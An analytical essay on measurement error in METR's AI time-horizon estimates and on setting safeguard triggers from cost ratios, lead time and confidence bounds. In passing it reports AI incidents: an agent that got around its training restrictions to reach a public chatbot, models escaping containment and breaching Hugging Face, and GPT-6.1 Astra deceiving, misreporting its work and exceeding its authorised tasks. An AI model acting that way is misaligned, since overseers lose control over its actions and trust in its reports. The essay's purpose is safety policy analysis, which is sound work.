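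*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis in November and also accounted for failed human attempts, whereas METR averages only the successful ones. If slower people tend to give up, the average comes from the faster people, and the task looks shorter than it is. Accounting for failures raised horizons by 28 to 47%, the opposite direction from METR's correction for noise.

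How much of that increase is justified depends on why people failed. METR has given little weight to its data on human success rates because participants had poor incentives to complete long tasks, according to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*. If someone quits a long task out of boredom, that is little evidence that the task takes longer than the times from successful attempts suggest. The full 47% is therefore probably too large a correction, though some increase seems justified.

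ErnestScribbler also found that including uncertainty in how long tasks take humans makes the intervals 14% wider. The increase is modest because errors in individual tasks partly cancel out. An error shared by all tasks would not cancel, and one as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

In the fitted curve, the probability of success depends only on log h − log t, so doubling every human time t also doubles the horizon h that fits the same results. The horizons of old and new models rise by the same factor, so the growth rate stays the same, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations.

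This robust trend is of limited help in setting a trigger at a fixed number of hours. If horizons double every four months, a 2.3-fold error moves the date a model crosses the threshold by almost five months. Another bias could affect the trend itself, but ErnestScribbler could not test for it without more data from METR. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look too short compared with the easier ones, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows.

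### What a doubling means

A designer who uses the doubling time to set an action line assumes that each doubling takes about the same improvement in the model. That assumption fails in the nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. Their simpler statistical model replaces the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve f, which all AI models share:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

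Here α is the AI model's ability, and β is a slope that all models share. At the 50% horizon the left side is zero, so f(log₂ h) = α/β. The flatter f is, the less ability a model must gain to double its horizon. If f rose only a fifth as fast as usual, for example, an improvement that normally doubles the horizon would multiply it by 32.

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. By December 2024, OpenAI's o1 had reached 40 minutes, according to Lee. Most of that tenfold rise was in the flat stretch, and Nguyen and Fithian suggest that the step from 4 to 15 minutes may have been quite small. Their method doesn't use release dates, so they don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But a doubling time that includes those years mixes easy doublings with harder ones. For an action line of 14 hours, it is safer to estimate the doubling time only from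 models with horizons above 30 minutes.

The flat stretch also makes some 80% horizons hard to interpret. The 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 27 minutes, just inside that stretch, where a slight difference in ability or chance could change the figure a lot. If a trigger were set at an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, whether it fired would depend heavily on such small differences, even if the model's 50% horizon was several hours.

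Even a well-measured past growth rate may not continue. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable statistical models to the TH1.1 data. The models fit the past about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. The 10% variation that ErnestScribbler found in doubling times is therefore too small a margin for a forecast over the lead time.

### The 16-hour ceiling

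Measuring a model's time horizon requires tasks that it fails as well as tasks that it completes. Once a model solves many of the hardest tasks in a suite, little evidence remains of where its ability ends. This problem, called saturation, is the main reason the interval for Opus 4.6 reaches 66 hours. That upper limit is more than twice the length of any task in TH1.1, so it comes from extending the curve beyond the data. Lee reported that METR's David Rein stressed that its staff were serious when they called the figure extremely noisy.

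With Opus 4.6's slope of about 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 41% of 30-hour tasks, and one with a 66-hour horizon would complete 62%. On a suite of ten such tasks, the models would be expected to complete about four and six, respectively. Chance could easily produce that difference, and the human times for the tasks might be wrong by a factor of four. A fourfold difference in the horizon can therefore be very hard to detect.

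In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. That month, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that the model's horizon was roughly 16 hours. METR warned at the same time that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with TH1.1.

This ceiling makes the upper end of an interval less reliable than the lower end. The lower limit for Opus 4.6, about five hours, is reasonable evidence that the horizon is at least that long, because TH1.1 has plenty of tasks in that range that the model completed or failed. The upper limit is much weaker evidence that the horizon is below 66 hours. TH1.1 can therefore show that a model has passed a five-hour threshold, but not that a leading model is still below a danger threshold of 40 hours. More tasks of two or eight hours would hardly help, because the suite needs tasks longer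 than 40 hours, including some that models fail.

### What the TH2 tasks add

On 20 November 2026, METR published results by Kinniment and colleagues that included the longer and more open-ended tasks known as TH2. Newsroom America reports that models continued to improve exponentially on tasks that a program can check. They did much worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

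Longer tasks allow a suite to measure longer horizons, but timing people on them takes a lot of work. Four successful attempts at a 100-hour task would take ten working weeks, not counting failed attempts. Suites with longer tasks are therefore likely to rely more on estimated completion times, which are less accurate than measured ones. Adding more tasks would reduce the random error in these estimates. But if experts tend to underestimate how long such projects take, they will underestimate the added tasks too, and the resulting horizons will be too short.

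If people have to judge the results of open-ended tasks, their standards affect the horizon. And if every model fails a task, as with the AI-designed evaluations, the task can't show how far the models are from succeeding. These failures set an upper limit on ability but no lower limit, which is the reverse of saturation. Combining open-ended tasks with the others in one horizon would also make the figure depend on the mix, since each added open-ended task would lower it.

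The gap between tests and ordinary work may be larger than any of the errors above. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests. The estimate for the same models on METR's scale would be 33 times as long. Part of that gap comes from whose working time is measured, because a specialist may be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled people on whom METR's timings are based. A danger threshold based on work inside an AI company would therefore need converting before it could be compared with METR's figures, although the gap isn't a measurement error for a trigger that refers to METR's tasks.

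### Combining the errors

Some of the corrections overlap, so a designer can't multiply them all together. For Opus 4.6, switching to the shared slope lowers the 50% horizon by about 30%, and removing the noise in human times lowers the standard estimate by 36%. Multiplying these two corrections would give a horizon of about five and a half hours, but METR got 7 hours 51 minutes when it applied both. With the noise removed, the other curves that METR tried on the full suite also gave around seven or eight hours.

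Leaving out the public tasks lowers the estimate further. With the standard curve, only private tasks and the noise removed, the horizon falls to 5 hours 20 minutes. Replacing the standard curve with either of two METR alternatives gives a slightly lower figure, just below the bottom of the published interval. METR is right that reasonable choices mostly keep the estimate inside the interval, but several of them combined can push it just below the lower bound.

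For independent errors in either direction, a better method is to add the squares of their logarithms:

combined factor = e^√((ln a)² + (ln b)²)

The upper limit of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.5 times the estimate (a). If the human times could also share an error of a factor of 2.3 (b), and an error that large is about as unlikely as a horizon at the edge of the interval, the combined upward factor is 6.7. This raises the upper limit from 66 to 80 hours, and the lower limit falls from 5.3 to 3.7 hours. Multiplying the two factors would give an upper limit of about 150 hours, but that assumes the worst case for both errors at once.

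The budget should also allow for a weak test set-up. METR tries out agent software on a small set of tasks and checks whether the model had enough text to work with. If better software would have helped, the published horizon is too low, and the bootstrap does not account for this error. The other known biases mostly make recent 50% horizons too high, except for the omission of failed human attempts. The table lists the effects on 50% horizons.

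| Source of error | Size | Likely direction of published figure | In the 95% interval? | Would more tasks of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 each way; 5.5 upwards for Opus 4.6 | Either | Yes | Yes |
| Public tasks | Usually 5–10%; 40% for Opus 4.6 | Too high for Opus 4.6 | Only if due to chance | Yes, if private |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% | Too high | No | Only partly |
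| Random error in human times | Makes intervals 14% wider | Either | No | Yes |
| Bias from noisy times of long tasks | About 30%, possibly 0–60% | Too high | No | No, it takes better timings |
| Failed human attempts left out | Including them adds 28–47% | Too low | No | No |
| Error shared by all human times | A factor of 2.3 each way, if as large as the spread between people | Unknown | No | No |
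| Weak agent software or budget | Varies by model | Too low | No | No |
| Ceiling of the suite | No reliable figure above 16 hours on TH1.1 | Unknown | Only partly | No, it takes longer tasks |

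## Weighing false alarms against missed thresholds

The margin needed for these errors depends on how much harm a false alarm would do compared with a missed threshold. A company can act on a small chance that the danger threshold has been passed if it loses little by acting early, or wait for better evidence if it would lose a lot and a late safeguard would do little harm. A simple rule converts the two harms into a confidence level, and the growth rate of horizons converts that level into months of margin.

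### From costs to a confidence level

Suppose a company has to decide today whether to start a safeguard. Let p be the probability that the true horizon has already passed the danger threshold. Let C_false be the loss from starting the safeguard when the horizon is still below the threshold (a false alarm), and let C_miss be the extra harm expected from waiting when the horizon is above it. Both are measured relative to the right decision, which has zero loss.

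Starting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and waiting has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Starting is cheaper if

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The company needs to judge only how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, so nobody has to put a dollar value on a catastrophe. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the company should act once p exceeds 1/20, or 5%. A 5% chance that the horizon is above 40 hours means that 40 hours is the 95th percentile of the possible horizons, so the company compares the 95th percentile with the danger threshold. At a ratio of 9:1 it uses the 90th percentile, and if both mistakes are equally bad it uses the median.

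A 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its top is the 97.5th percentile. Triggering safeguards when the top of METR's published interval reaches the threshold implies that a missed threshold is 39 times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not anyone at the company has discussed how to weigh the two errors.

The ratio also depends on the safeguard. Unnecessary monitoring wastes some staff time and computing power, while an unnecessary halt to training delays every later model. The same measurement can therefore justify extra monitoring but not a halt, which is the argument for starting safeguards in stages.

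### Why an interval is not enough

The rule requires the probability that a particular model's horizon is above 40 hours, which a confidence interval does not provide. The interval describes how reliable the method is. If METR repeated its whole exercise many times with fresh tasks, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true horizon, provided the method has no bias. The probability for one model also depends on what was plausible before the test.

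Quite a lot was known about Claude Opus 4.6's likely time horizon before it was measured. Claude Opus 4.5, which Cotra notes came out only two and a half months earlier, had a measured time horizon of about five hours. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 uses none of this information, because the bootstrap described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) treats each model independently.

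The easiest way to get a probability is to treat the spread of the bootstrap results as the probability distribution of the true horizon. This assumes that, before the test, the true horizon was as likely to be between 5 and 10 hours as between 50 and 100. That is a reasonable default, but a policy has to state it as an added assumption.

### Opus 4.6 against a 40-hour threshold

If the horizon above the 12-hour estimate follows a lognormal distribution, its logarithm follows the upper half of a bell curve centered on ln(12). The upper limit of 66 hours is the 97.5th percentile, which is 1.96 standard deviations above the center. Since ln(66/12) = 1.70, one standard deviation is 1.70/1.96, or 0.87. A danger threshold of 40 hours is ln(40/12) = 1.20 above the center, or 1.38 standard deviations, so the chance that the true horizon exceeds it is about 8%.

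With an 8% chance of having passed the threshold, acting is worthwhile if a miss would be more than about 11.5 times as bad as a false alarm (0.92/0.08). The company should wait for more evidence if a miss would be 9 times as bad, and act if it would be 19 times as bad. Other inputs would change the answer considerably.

| Change to the example | Chance that the threshold has been passed | Acting pays if a miss costs more than |
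|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11 false alarms |
| Danger threshold of 20 hours | 28% | 2.6 |
| Danger threshold of 80 hours | 1.5% | 67 |
| Upper limit of 80 hours, to allow for a shared error in human times | 11% | 8 |
| Estimate of 8 hours after bias corrections, with the same relative spread | 3% | 30 |

The danger threshold, which testing can't determine, affects the break-even ratio most. Moving the threshold from 80 hours to 20 lowers the ratio from 67 to 2.6. The statistical corrections matter less, though reducing the estimate to 8 hours would still change the decision for a company that uses a ratio of 19:1.

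Prior expectations can matter even more. Suppose a reviewer had expected a horizon of about 8 hours from the trend since Opus 4.5, and was 95% sure that this was right to within a factor of five. Combining that expectation with METR's result gives only about a 1% chance that the threshold has been crossed, so a miss would have to be roughly 100 times as bad as a false alarm to justify triggering the safeguards. The reviewer may well be right, but a company that can choose its prior expectation after the test can find a reason to dismiss almost any trigger. It is therefore safer to fix a default expectation in advance and accept some extra false alarms.

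The shape of the upper tail matters less at 40 hours than far beyond the data. The lognormal gives an 8% chance that the horizon exceeds 40 hours. A heavier-tailed distribution with the same upper limit of 66 hours (Student's t with three degrees of freedom, on the logarithmic scale) gives 5.5%. At the 350 working hours of the two-month proposal, the lognormal gives 0.005% and the heavier tail 0.4%. Both curves are defensible, but their estimates there differ 80-fold, so neither is evidence about horizons of that length.

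These calculations are most useful while the estimate is well below the threshold, which may no longer be true for leading models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week. If the best estimate is right at a 40-hour threshold, the chance that the model has passed it is about one half, however wide the interval, and acting is the better choice if a missed threshold would be worse than a false alarm.

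### Turning error into months

Because horizons grow by doubling, any error in the horizon corresponds to a length of time:

months lost = doubling time × log₂ k

Here k is the factor by which the measurement is too low. Faisal gives a current doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, which matches the tenfold yearly growth that *METR Time Horizons* derived from METR's January update. At that pace, a measurement that is too low by a factor of two delays the trigger by 3.6 months. A factor of 5.5, the upper side of the interval for Opus 4.6, delays it by almost nine months. At the older doubling time of seven months, the same errors delay it by 7 and 17 months.

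*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The November figure does not show that slowdown yet. Forecasts have also been too low. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. GPT-6 Astra reached 40 hours, a full working week, with more than a month of the year left. That is 1.7 times the forecast, a difference of about 2.7 months of growth.

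Combining this formula with the cost ratio shows how many months earlier a company should act to allow for measurement error. The table uses a doubling time of 3.6 months and compares an interval whose upper end is twice the estimate with one like Opus 4.6's.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Act if the chance exceeds | Percentile to use | Months of margin, top of interval at 2 times the estimate | Months of margin, top at 5.5 times |
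|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 50th | 0 | 0 |
| 9:1 | 10% | 90th | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 19:1 | 5% | 95th | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| 39:1 | 2.5% | 97.5th | 3.6 | 8.9 |
| 99:1 | 1% | 99th | 4.3 | 10.5 |

The quality of the measurement matters more than the ratio. Raising the ratio from 9:1 to 99:1 adds about two months of margin if the interval is narrow, but even at 9:1, using the wide interval instead of the narrow one adds more than three months. A company that dislikes early triggers therefore has a good reason to pay for longer tasks and better human timings, because narrowing the interval could let it start its safeguards three months later without accepting more risk.

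### Lead time and measurement lag

So far, p has been the chance that the horizon has already passed the danger threshold. Because of the lead time, the company should instead set p to the chance that the horizon will have passed it by the time the safeguard works.

That correction changes the example substantially. Suppose the safeguard takes six months and the measurement is a month old when the company acts on it. In seven months, a 12-hour horizon grows to about 46 hours at the current pace, and the chance of having passed 40 hours rises from 8% to about 56%. Starting work on the safeguard then makes sense even if a miss is no worse than a false alarm. If the safeguard takes only one month and the measurement is two weeks old, the chance is about 15%, and starting makes sense only if a miss is at least about six times as bad as a false alarm.

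Actual lag can exceed a one-month allowance. A METR evaluation takes one to two weeks at best, partly because crashes and faulty tasks often force restarts, and publication can take much longer. METR added GPT-5.2 to its chart on 4 February 2026, roughly two months after OpenAI released it. In May it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models with no time-horizon estimate. METR says its capacity is limited and does not promise to cover every model, so a trigger that relies on its public chart might never fire for a model that METR skips.

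Companies also use models before they release them. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that when METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, it obtained better scores for three internal models than for any public one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. Including recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A loss-of-control safeguard should count time from when a company first gives a model real work, which may be long before its customers get it.

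A thorough assessment itself causes delay. Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow by about 60% in 11 weeks. Anthropic's August estimate of less than a twofold speed-up could likewise have been out of date by November, even if it was correct when made. METR's estimate, published that month, ranged from a 1.3-fold to a threefold speed-up.

Putting error, lead time and lag together gives the action line:

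action line = danger threshold / (k × 2^((lead time + lag) / doubling time))

With a 40-hour threshold, six months of lead time, one month of lag and no allowance for error (k = 1), the line is at 10.4 hours. At a cost ratio of 9:1, k is about 1.6 for the narrow interval, which lowers the line to 6.6 hours, and about 3 for the wide interval, which lowers it to 3.4 hours. The company must allow for error only once. If it compares the 90th percentile of a measurement with the line, the line should be at 10.4 hours, because the percentile already allows for error.

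Time horizons also grow in jumps. The best estimate rose from under 5 hours for Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in two and a half months, an increase that would take nearly five months at about the current trend. A model can therefore be well past the action line when it is first tested. Testing during training would catch some of these jumps earlier.

If progress speeds up further, measurement errors will amount to less time, but more doublings will fit into the lead time. At a doubling time of 1.8 months, an error of a factor of two amounts to only 1.8 months. But the seven months of lead time and lag would allow almost four doublings, so the action line would fall to 2.7 hours before any allowance for error, a level that leading models passed in 2025. A company in this position would gain more from preparing the safeguard in advance than from a better test.

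A safeguard's lead time can be short if the equipment already exists, as an incident at OpenAI shows. On 20 September 2026, an agent that was supposed to train offline got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then suspended training, evaluations and tool use with its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions. A company can stop a run within hours because it needs only a working monitor and someone with the authority to act. Making a model hard to steal takes much longer, even under an emergency order.

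### What early action costs

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra roughly shows what a developer loses by withholding a release. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*, 2026). It had planned an October launch. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

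OpenAI acted on faults it had found in the model's behaviour, so this was not a false alarm, and no capability threshold was involved. But a false alarm that blocked a release would cause a company many of the same losses. In this case the delay was short, and the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, though it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so the only revenue it lost was the extra that a better model would have brought in over a few weeks. It also had engineering work to do, and Mint describes a trade-off between making the model persist with difficult work and keeping it from doing things that nobody had authorised.

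A halt to training would be much more disruptive, because it also delays later models. Security can be just as disruptive for a small company. In a 2025 talk, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Chris Painter, recounted one developer's warning that strict security requirements might force a team of 30 to stop its research and work only on security. A large company might assign 30 people to security without halting anything. The harm of a false alarm relative to a missed threshold can therefore differ greatly between two companies with the same trigger. A regulator that wants a common action line might do better to subsidise security for small developers than to give them a later trigger.

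Painter also argues that people who doubt the danger should not mind such commitments, because if they are right and dangerous abilities are far away, no safeguard will ever become necessary. This argument holds only if the test is accurate. A noisy test can trigger safeguards while the sceptics are still right, and their companies then pay for protection they don't need yet. But Painter has also found that written commitments lead companies to hire security and safety staff earlier than they otherwise would. Early hiring shortens the lead time for safeguards, so some of the money spent on a false alarm is useful even if the danger comes later than expected.

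Competition raises C_false and lowers the part of C_miss that one company can prevent, because a company that stops while its competitors continue may lose its position without making anyone safer. Both effects are much stronger for a halt than for security, since security helps keep rivals from getting a stolen copy of the leading model. Painter describes a case in which a developer believes that dangerous systems are already widely available and that its own inaction would add to the risk. Early proposals for safeguard policies included an escape clause that would let the developer continue if it told the authorities that the risk was intolerable and called for state intervention.

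### What a missed threshold costs

The incidents of 2026 are poor evidence about the largest possible losses, because people recovered from them. Free Press Journal lists two OpenAI models that escaped containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and another that accessed Australia's health system database. These incidents show that containment fails in practice, but not how often a failure would become permanent if the model could copy itself elsewhere or if someone stole it. A company that retrains a faulty model still cannot recall a stolen copy.

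C_miss is also smaller than the harm from a catastrophe, because most months without a safeguard would presumably pass without a catastrophe. It equals that harm multiplied by the chance that the missing safeguard leads to a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would be 50,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, and each month without the safeguard carried a one in a thousand chance of causing one. A one-month miss would then be 50 times as harmful as a false alarm. If another reviewer put the monthly chance at one in ten thousand, the ratio would be 5, and the two reviewers would disagree about Opus 4.6. The length of the miss matters just as much. Testing every month instead of every six months shortens each possible miss, so it becomes reasonable to tolerate a somewhat higher p.

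### Irreversible harm or a worn-out commitment

Some people think the possible harm is so large that no realistic false alarm could outweigh it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*. thezvi considers it realistic, though unlikely, that humanity could lose control over its future during 2027. Mother Jones notes that many premises of these arguments are hotly contested, and that even within the AI safety community, most people expect such extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

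Under this rule, as C_miss grows without limit, the probability that justifies action falls to zero, so every new model sets off the trigger and measuring horizons has no purpose. Someone who holds this position should argue for a pause now, as Christiano does, rather than for a trigger with a very cautious confidence level.

Others worry more about false alarms. When METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at about 16 hours in May 2026, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success on half of all tasks is a low bar, that the tasks cover only software, and that few exponential trends last. Horizons have since kept growing, although models still do much worse on work that requires judgment. The gap between 80% horizons on the benchmark and in real work is 33-fold at OpenAI, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at 41-fold at Google. If a gap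 of that size persisted, a model with an 80% horizon of 40 hours on the benchmark would manage only about an hour of real research work at the same reliability. These are objections to a low danger threshold more than to a high cost ratio. A designer who accepts them should raise the threshold rather than require more certainty that a badly placed one has been passed.

After a few expensive false alarms, managers might also weaken the trigger or abandon it, and it would then be missing when it was needed. The evidence for this is thin. Anthropic replaced its 2023 trigger after deciding that models at that level did not need the stronger protection. This shows that a company will drop a trigger it considers too low, but the problem was one badly set threshold, not a series of false alarms. Real incidents can also strengthen a commitment. OpenAI reports that the effort its researchers documented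 on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, and that growth picked up significantly after its response to the Hugging Face incident in July.

Even so, the argument has more force than it first appears to, because the loss of a trigger leads to missed thresholds. Let w be the chance that a false alarm causes the company to drop the trigger, multiplied by the chance that the trigger would otherwise have prevented a later miss. If c stands for the ordinary costs of delay, the full cost of a false alarm is

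C_false = c + w × C_miss

The harm from a miss now appears on both sides of the comparison, so the probability that justifies action cannot fall below w / (1 + w), however large C_miss becomes. If a false alarm has a 20% chance of ending the commitment, and the trigger would have had a 50% chance of preventing a later miss, w is 0.1 and the limit is about 9%. A reviewer who accepted these invented figures would not act on the 8% chance for Opus 4.6. If only 4% of false alarms ended the commitment, the limit would be about 2%, and the reviewer could act.

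People who agree that the harm would be irreversible can still disagree about the confidence level, because they differ on how easily a company gives up its promises. It would be perverse to let a company use its own unreliability as a reason to act later. If w is high, it is better to put the trigger in a contract or law that the company cannot change after an awkward result.

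## Acting on the upper confidence bound

A company can allow for measurement error by basing the trigger on the upper confidence bound, the top of the range of horizons compatible with the test data. The safeguard starts when this bound reaches the action line, even if the best estimate is still well below it. The action line then only has to allow for growth in the horizon during the lead time and lag.

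The choice matters most for a model right at the threshold. If its true horizon is exactly 14 hours and the test has no bias, the best estimate falls below 14 hours in about half of all tests, so a trigger that uses the estimate misses the model that often. The top of a 95% interval falls below 14 hours in only 2.5% of tests. A company that considers a missed threshold less than 39 times as bad as a false alarm would use a lower percentile, but the examples here mostly use the top of the 95% interval because METR publishes it.

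### The burden of proof

If a safeguard starts when the upper bound of the confidence interval reaches the threshold, the company has to prove that the model is below the threshold, and an imprecise test counts against the company. Starting it only when the lower bound passes the threshold means someone has to prove that the model is above it, so an imprecise test favours the company. Anthropic's earlier default also put the burden on the company, by treating a model as having crossed a threshold unless tests showed otherwise.

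Medical researchers face a similar problem when they test whether a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. Finding no significant difference proves little, because a small trial would rarely detect a difference even if it existed. In a non-inferiority trial, the drug's sponsor therefore decides in advance the largest loss of benefit that doctors could accept, called the margin. The new drug passes only if the confidence interval rules out a larger loss.

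Suppose two antibiotics each cure 85% of the patients in a trial, and the new one passes only if it is unlikely to be more than 10 percentage points worse. With 50 patients on each drug, the new one could plausibly be up to 14 points worse, so it fails. With 200 on each and the same cure rates, it could plausibly be at most 7 points worse, so it passes.

The action line corresponds to the non-inferiority margin, and long tasks correspond to patients. A known weakness of these trials also applies here. If many patients forget their pills, the two groups look alike, and an inferior drug can pass. Similarly, poor agent software or a small budget lowers a model's measured horizon and helps the company pass. Under the upper-bound rule, a small sample makes passing harder but careless testing does not, so the evaluator also needs evidence that the set-up brought out what the model can do.

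### Computing the bound

The calculation starts with the horizons from METR's bootstrap, which resamples task families, tasks and runs and refits the curve each time. With 10,000 horizons sorted from shortest to longest, the 97.5th percentile is the 9,750th value. The analyst then raises this value to account for errors that the resampling leaves out.

Some fitted curves may never cross 50% success, which leaves them without a horizon. This sometimes happened when METR added noise to the human times for Claude Opus 4.6 and fitted a flexible curve. If the predicted success rate is still above 50% at the longest tasks, the analyst should count the fit as a horizon above any trigger threshold, because discarding it would remove a result that suggests a long horizon. If more than 2.5% of the fits end this way, the 97.5th percentile has no finite value.

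The resampling can include random errors in human times. METR's measurements suggest a standard deviation, in natural-log units, of 0.78/√n for a task with n successful human attempts and 1.05 for a task whose length an expert estimated. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* omits this step and warns that its intervals are too narrow as a result. The added noise also tends to raise the horizons of the strongest models, so the analyst should use it to widen the interval but not to move the best estimate.

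Resampling cannot reveal an error that all the human times share, so the policy has to state an allowance for it. A reviewer can combine this allowance with the sampling error using the same sum of squares as for Opus 4.6 earlier. To protect against any shared error up to the allowance, the reviewer should instead multiply the top of the interval by the allowance, which gives a higher bound.

### Opus 4.5 on two suites

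On 19 December 2025, METR published its first time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, 4 hours 49 minutes. One of the method's main authors wrote in METR's note on misreadings that they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Six weeks after that estimate, METR released TH1.1, which more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer.

| | Original suite | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
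| Tasks of 8 hours or longer | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks that people completed under timed conditions | 6 | 5 |
| Best estimate for Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min |
| 95% interval | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Top divided by estimate | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| Upper bound with a shared error of 1.5 | About 22 h | About 13 h |
| Upper bound with a shared error of 2.3 | About 26 h | About 17 h |

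With an action line of 14 hours and no allowance for shared error, Opus 4.5 would have set off the trigger on the original suite but not on TH1.1. From the original suite to TH1.1, the best estimate rose by 11% but the upper bound fell by 40%, a drop equal to almost three months of growth if horizons double every 3.6 months. With the lower line of 10.4 hours, which also allows for a month's lag, the upper bound from either suite would have set off the trigger. At the 90th percentile, the bounds are roughly 12 and 9 hours, so only the original suite's would have crossed the lower line.

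The new tasks, rather than the new testing software, seem to have narrowed the interval, because the upper bound was still about 21 hours when METR ran the original tasks on the new software. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from the estimate to the lower bound shrank by a factor of about 1.5, as the square-root rule predicts for an increase from 14 long tasks to 31. The distance to the upper bound shrank by a factor of 1.75. Near the ceiling of a suite, additional long tasks probably narrow the interval more than the square-root rule predicts, because each one that the model fails makes a very long horizon less plausible. METR also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, so the added tasks may not account for all of the narrowing.

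Part of the gain is less solid because most of the long tasks in TH1.1 have estimated lengths, which the bootstrap treats as exact. People had completed only 5 of its 31 long tasks under timed conditions, compared with 6 of 14 in the original suite. The allowance for shared error therefore matters more on TH1.1. Opus 4.5 stays under the 14-hour line if the allowance is 1.5 but not if it is 2.3, and the cutoff is about 1.65. The policy should set the allowance before anyone sees the result, and make it larger when task lengths are estimated rather than timed.

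### Paying for a later trigger

The upper-bound rule rewards a company that pays for long tasks, because a narrower interval can justify starting safeguards later. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one successful attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Four successful attempts at each of 20 such tasks would cost at least $640,000, plus the cost of failed ones. A leading AI company would lose far more from delaying a major model by even a few weeks.

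But a better task suite can also raise the upper bound. TH1.1 raised the estimate for GPT-5 from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, and the top of the interval from 4 hours 41 minutes to 8 hours. GPT-5 was further from the ceiling of the original suite, so its interval had less room to narrow, and the new tasks made the model look more capable. With an action line of six hours, switching to TH1.1 would have set off the trigger. This makes the incentive healthier, because a company that pays for a better suite gets more accurate information and may learn that it needs to act sooner.

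The benefit can also be brief. On 20 February 2026, three weeks after releasing TH1.1, METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart. Even after METR corrected a fitting mistake in March, the model's upper bound was 66 hours. A company with a 14-hour threshold would have started its safeguard in December, received evidence in late January that it could stop, and had to start again in February. Stopping should therefore require stronger evidence than a single upper bound just below the threshold, such as two consecutive results below it, with the newer one from a more capable model.

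### When the bound misleads

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Completing all five would be reasonable evidence that a model's true success rate on such tasks is above 55%, because a model with a 55% rate would do so only about 5% of the time. But the result would also be compatible with a rate of 100%, and therefore with a horizon of any length. The upper bound would then mostly reflect a shortage of hard tasks, and the trigger would fire whether the true horizon was 20 hours or 2,000.

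METR's curve can hide this problem because it can extend beyond the data, as it did for Opus 4.6. Developers can guard against false precision by treating the upper bound as missing whenever it is longer than the suite's longest task. By that test, TH1.1 gave a usable upper bound for Opus 4.5 but not for Opus 4.6. A saturated suite still has some use, since METR expects that TH1.1 can distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones.

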